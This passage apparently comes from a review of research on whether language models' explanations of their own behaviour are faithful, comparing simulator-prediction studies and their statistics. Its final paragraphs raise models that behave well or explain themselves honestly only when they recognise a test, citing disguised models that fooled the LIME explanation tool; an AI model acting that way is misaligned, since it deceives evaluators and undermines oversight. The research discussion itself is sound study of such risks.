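These experiments provide questions with known answers, for example whether renaming the inputs would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave these questions to five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The simulators read the conversation with or without the model's own explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, did not improve the predictions. Three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help a simulator either.

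Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on the results of earlier experiments, in two ways. One taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The trained models did this well on new conversations, including some from a different source, and predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

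The training also carried over to a test in which users described a dispute and gave their own opinion of who was at fault. The model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the small model always predicted a change, so it was right half the time. After training, it correctly predicted a change in 82 per cent of the cases in which the opinion mattered and wrongly predicted one in 9 per cent of the others. The large model correctly predicted none of the changes before training and only 11 per cent afterwards.

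The second kind of training taught the models to write an explanation of their behaviour, with experiments to support it. The training had no consistent benefit. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. The researchers also planted a hint in the prompt and asked the model why it had given its answer. Training raised the large model's accuracy about the hint's influence from 59 to 68 per cent, but did not improve the small model's.

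Karvonen and colleagues think these tests may understate what the models learned. When a single phrase had clearly caused the behaviour, all the trained models mentioned it more often than before training. But the same software produced both the training data and the test, so the researchers treat this result as preliminary.

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so it may no longer behave like the original version that the training data describe. In one run, the researchers penalised changes to the small model's ordinary behaviour. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions about itself were no better than without the penalty.

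Someone who can run the model has little need for these predictions, because they can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but they see the test as practice for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

### Why the results differ

The studies used very different counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues changed one or two facts in a short description, whereas Karvonen and colleagues edited long conversations in which many things could have caused the behaviour. The distance between the original and the counterfactual matters even within one data set. The normalised gain for a Qwen model fell when Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five facts to change instead of one.

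How much an explanation helps also depends on how the question is edited. In Hong and Roth's study of general-knowledge questions, replacing a key term (such as a car with a sports car) usually produced the largest gains for the weaker simulator. Changing a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds", produced some of the largest gains for the stronger one. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-up questions.

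Stronger simulators have less to gain from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65 to 77 per cent, but that of Gemini 3 Flash only from 79 to 84. Explanations can also make a simulator less accurate. Suppose a simulator always follows the predictions that explanations suggest, and these are right 75 per cent of the time. Its accuracy will be 75 per cent, which is a gain of 10 points if it would have scored 65 per cent without explanations, but a loss of 10 if it would have scored 85. This could produce the pattern that Karvonen and colleagues found, although real simulators do not follow every explanation.

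The gain from an explanation also depends on what the simulator knows without it. Mayne and colleagues normally showed the simulators the model's original answer. When they compared explanations with a baseline that left out this answer, the smallest Qwen model went from one of the lowest gains to the highest in its family. That model gives nearly the same answer to everything, so a simulator that sees one answer can predict most of the others, whatever the explanation says.

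Another possible baseline is to predict that the model will repeat its original answer. Without explanations, the simulators predicted a change when there was none at rates between 17 and 39 per cent. Explanations reduced these rates to between 12 and 20 per cent. This corrects the simulators' errors, as Mayne and colleagues say, but any text that makes the original answer sound well founded might have a similar effect.

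This effect could be large. Among cases where the answer stayed the same, the share in which the simulator gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change fell from 35 to 18 per cent, and its overall accuracy rose by 11 points. If the answer stayed the same in at least 64 per cent of all cases, the fall in false predictions would be enough to explain the whole rise, and the explanations would not have helped this simulator recognise the cases where the answer did change.

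### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help as much by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Family explained | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference |
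|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, and each difference was statistically significant. But the substitutes produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what helped the simulators was not specific to the model they were predicting. Hong and Roth found something similar with the Wikipedia passages. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2.

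An example from Mayne and colleagues shows what the remaining difference might be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the person had joined, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the altered case, the employee had more education and had worked there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted a model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

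Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information unavailable to an outsider. The comparison does not quite establish this, because Claude was explaining its own answer, not trying to work out GPT-5.2's reasons. An outsider who had studied GPT-5.2's behaviour might have explained it just as well.

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison for their yes-or-no predictions by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical evidence, first about Qwen's behaviour and then about Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model that produced it did. This counts against privileged access, at least in small models. The question remains open, because Li and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that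 their more varied task may need more training data before an advantage appears.

### From better predictions to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. They then treat a gain in prediction as evidence that an explanation is faithful. But the principle does not guarantee that every helpful explanation is faithful. The full argument needs four steps:

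1. Simulators predict a model's answers better with its explanations than without them.
2. The explanations therefore contain information that helps predict those answers.
3. That information is about this model in particular, not just about the subject.
4. It describes what actually produced the model's answers.

The third step can fail if an explanation only conveys the model's general competence. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no medical questions, and a reader is right about 70 per cent. The reader learns some medicine from the model's explanations, and the reader's accuracy rises to 85 per cent. If the model's mistakes and the reader's are unrelated, and the reader always predicts that the model will give the answer the reader thinks is right, those predictions are correct 66 per cent of the time before reading the explanations and 78 per cent afterwards. The normalised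 gain is 35 per cent, the same as GPT-5.2's, although the reader has learned nothing about how this model reaches its answers and would have gained as much from any other competent model's explanations.

The comparison with other models' explanations is therefore the best evidence for the third step. It supports an effect specific to each model of 2 to 4 points of normalised gain, rather than the full gain of about 30 points.

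The fourth step can fail even when an explanation fits one model especially well. Karvonen and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering to choose two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the programme had been a big hit, but the programme was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. If they had changed only the other programmes, the popularity explanation might have predicted every choice while being wrong about the main cause.

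An explanation can also be faithful without improving a simulator's predictions, as the eight-feature apartment model illustrated. A strong simulator may have already inferred the same information from the conversation.

The four steps also depend on the tested inputs resembling the ones that matter. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they say it is unknown how faithfulness in that setting relates to faithfulness when a model tries to hide its reasoning. A model that could recognise a test might explain itself accurately only during the test, much as the disguised models in the attack on LIME behaved harmlessly only when the explanation software was examining them.
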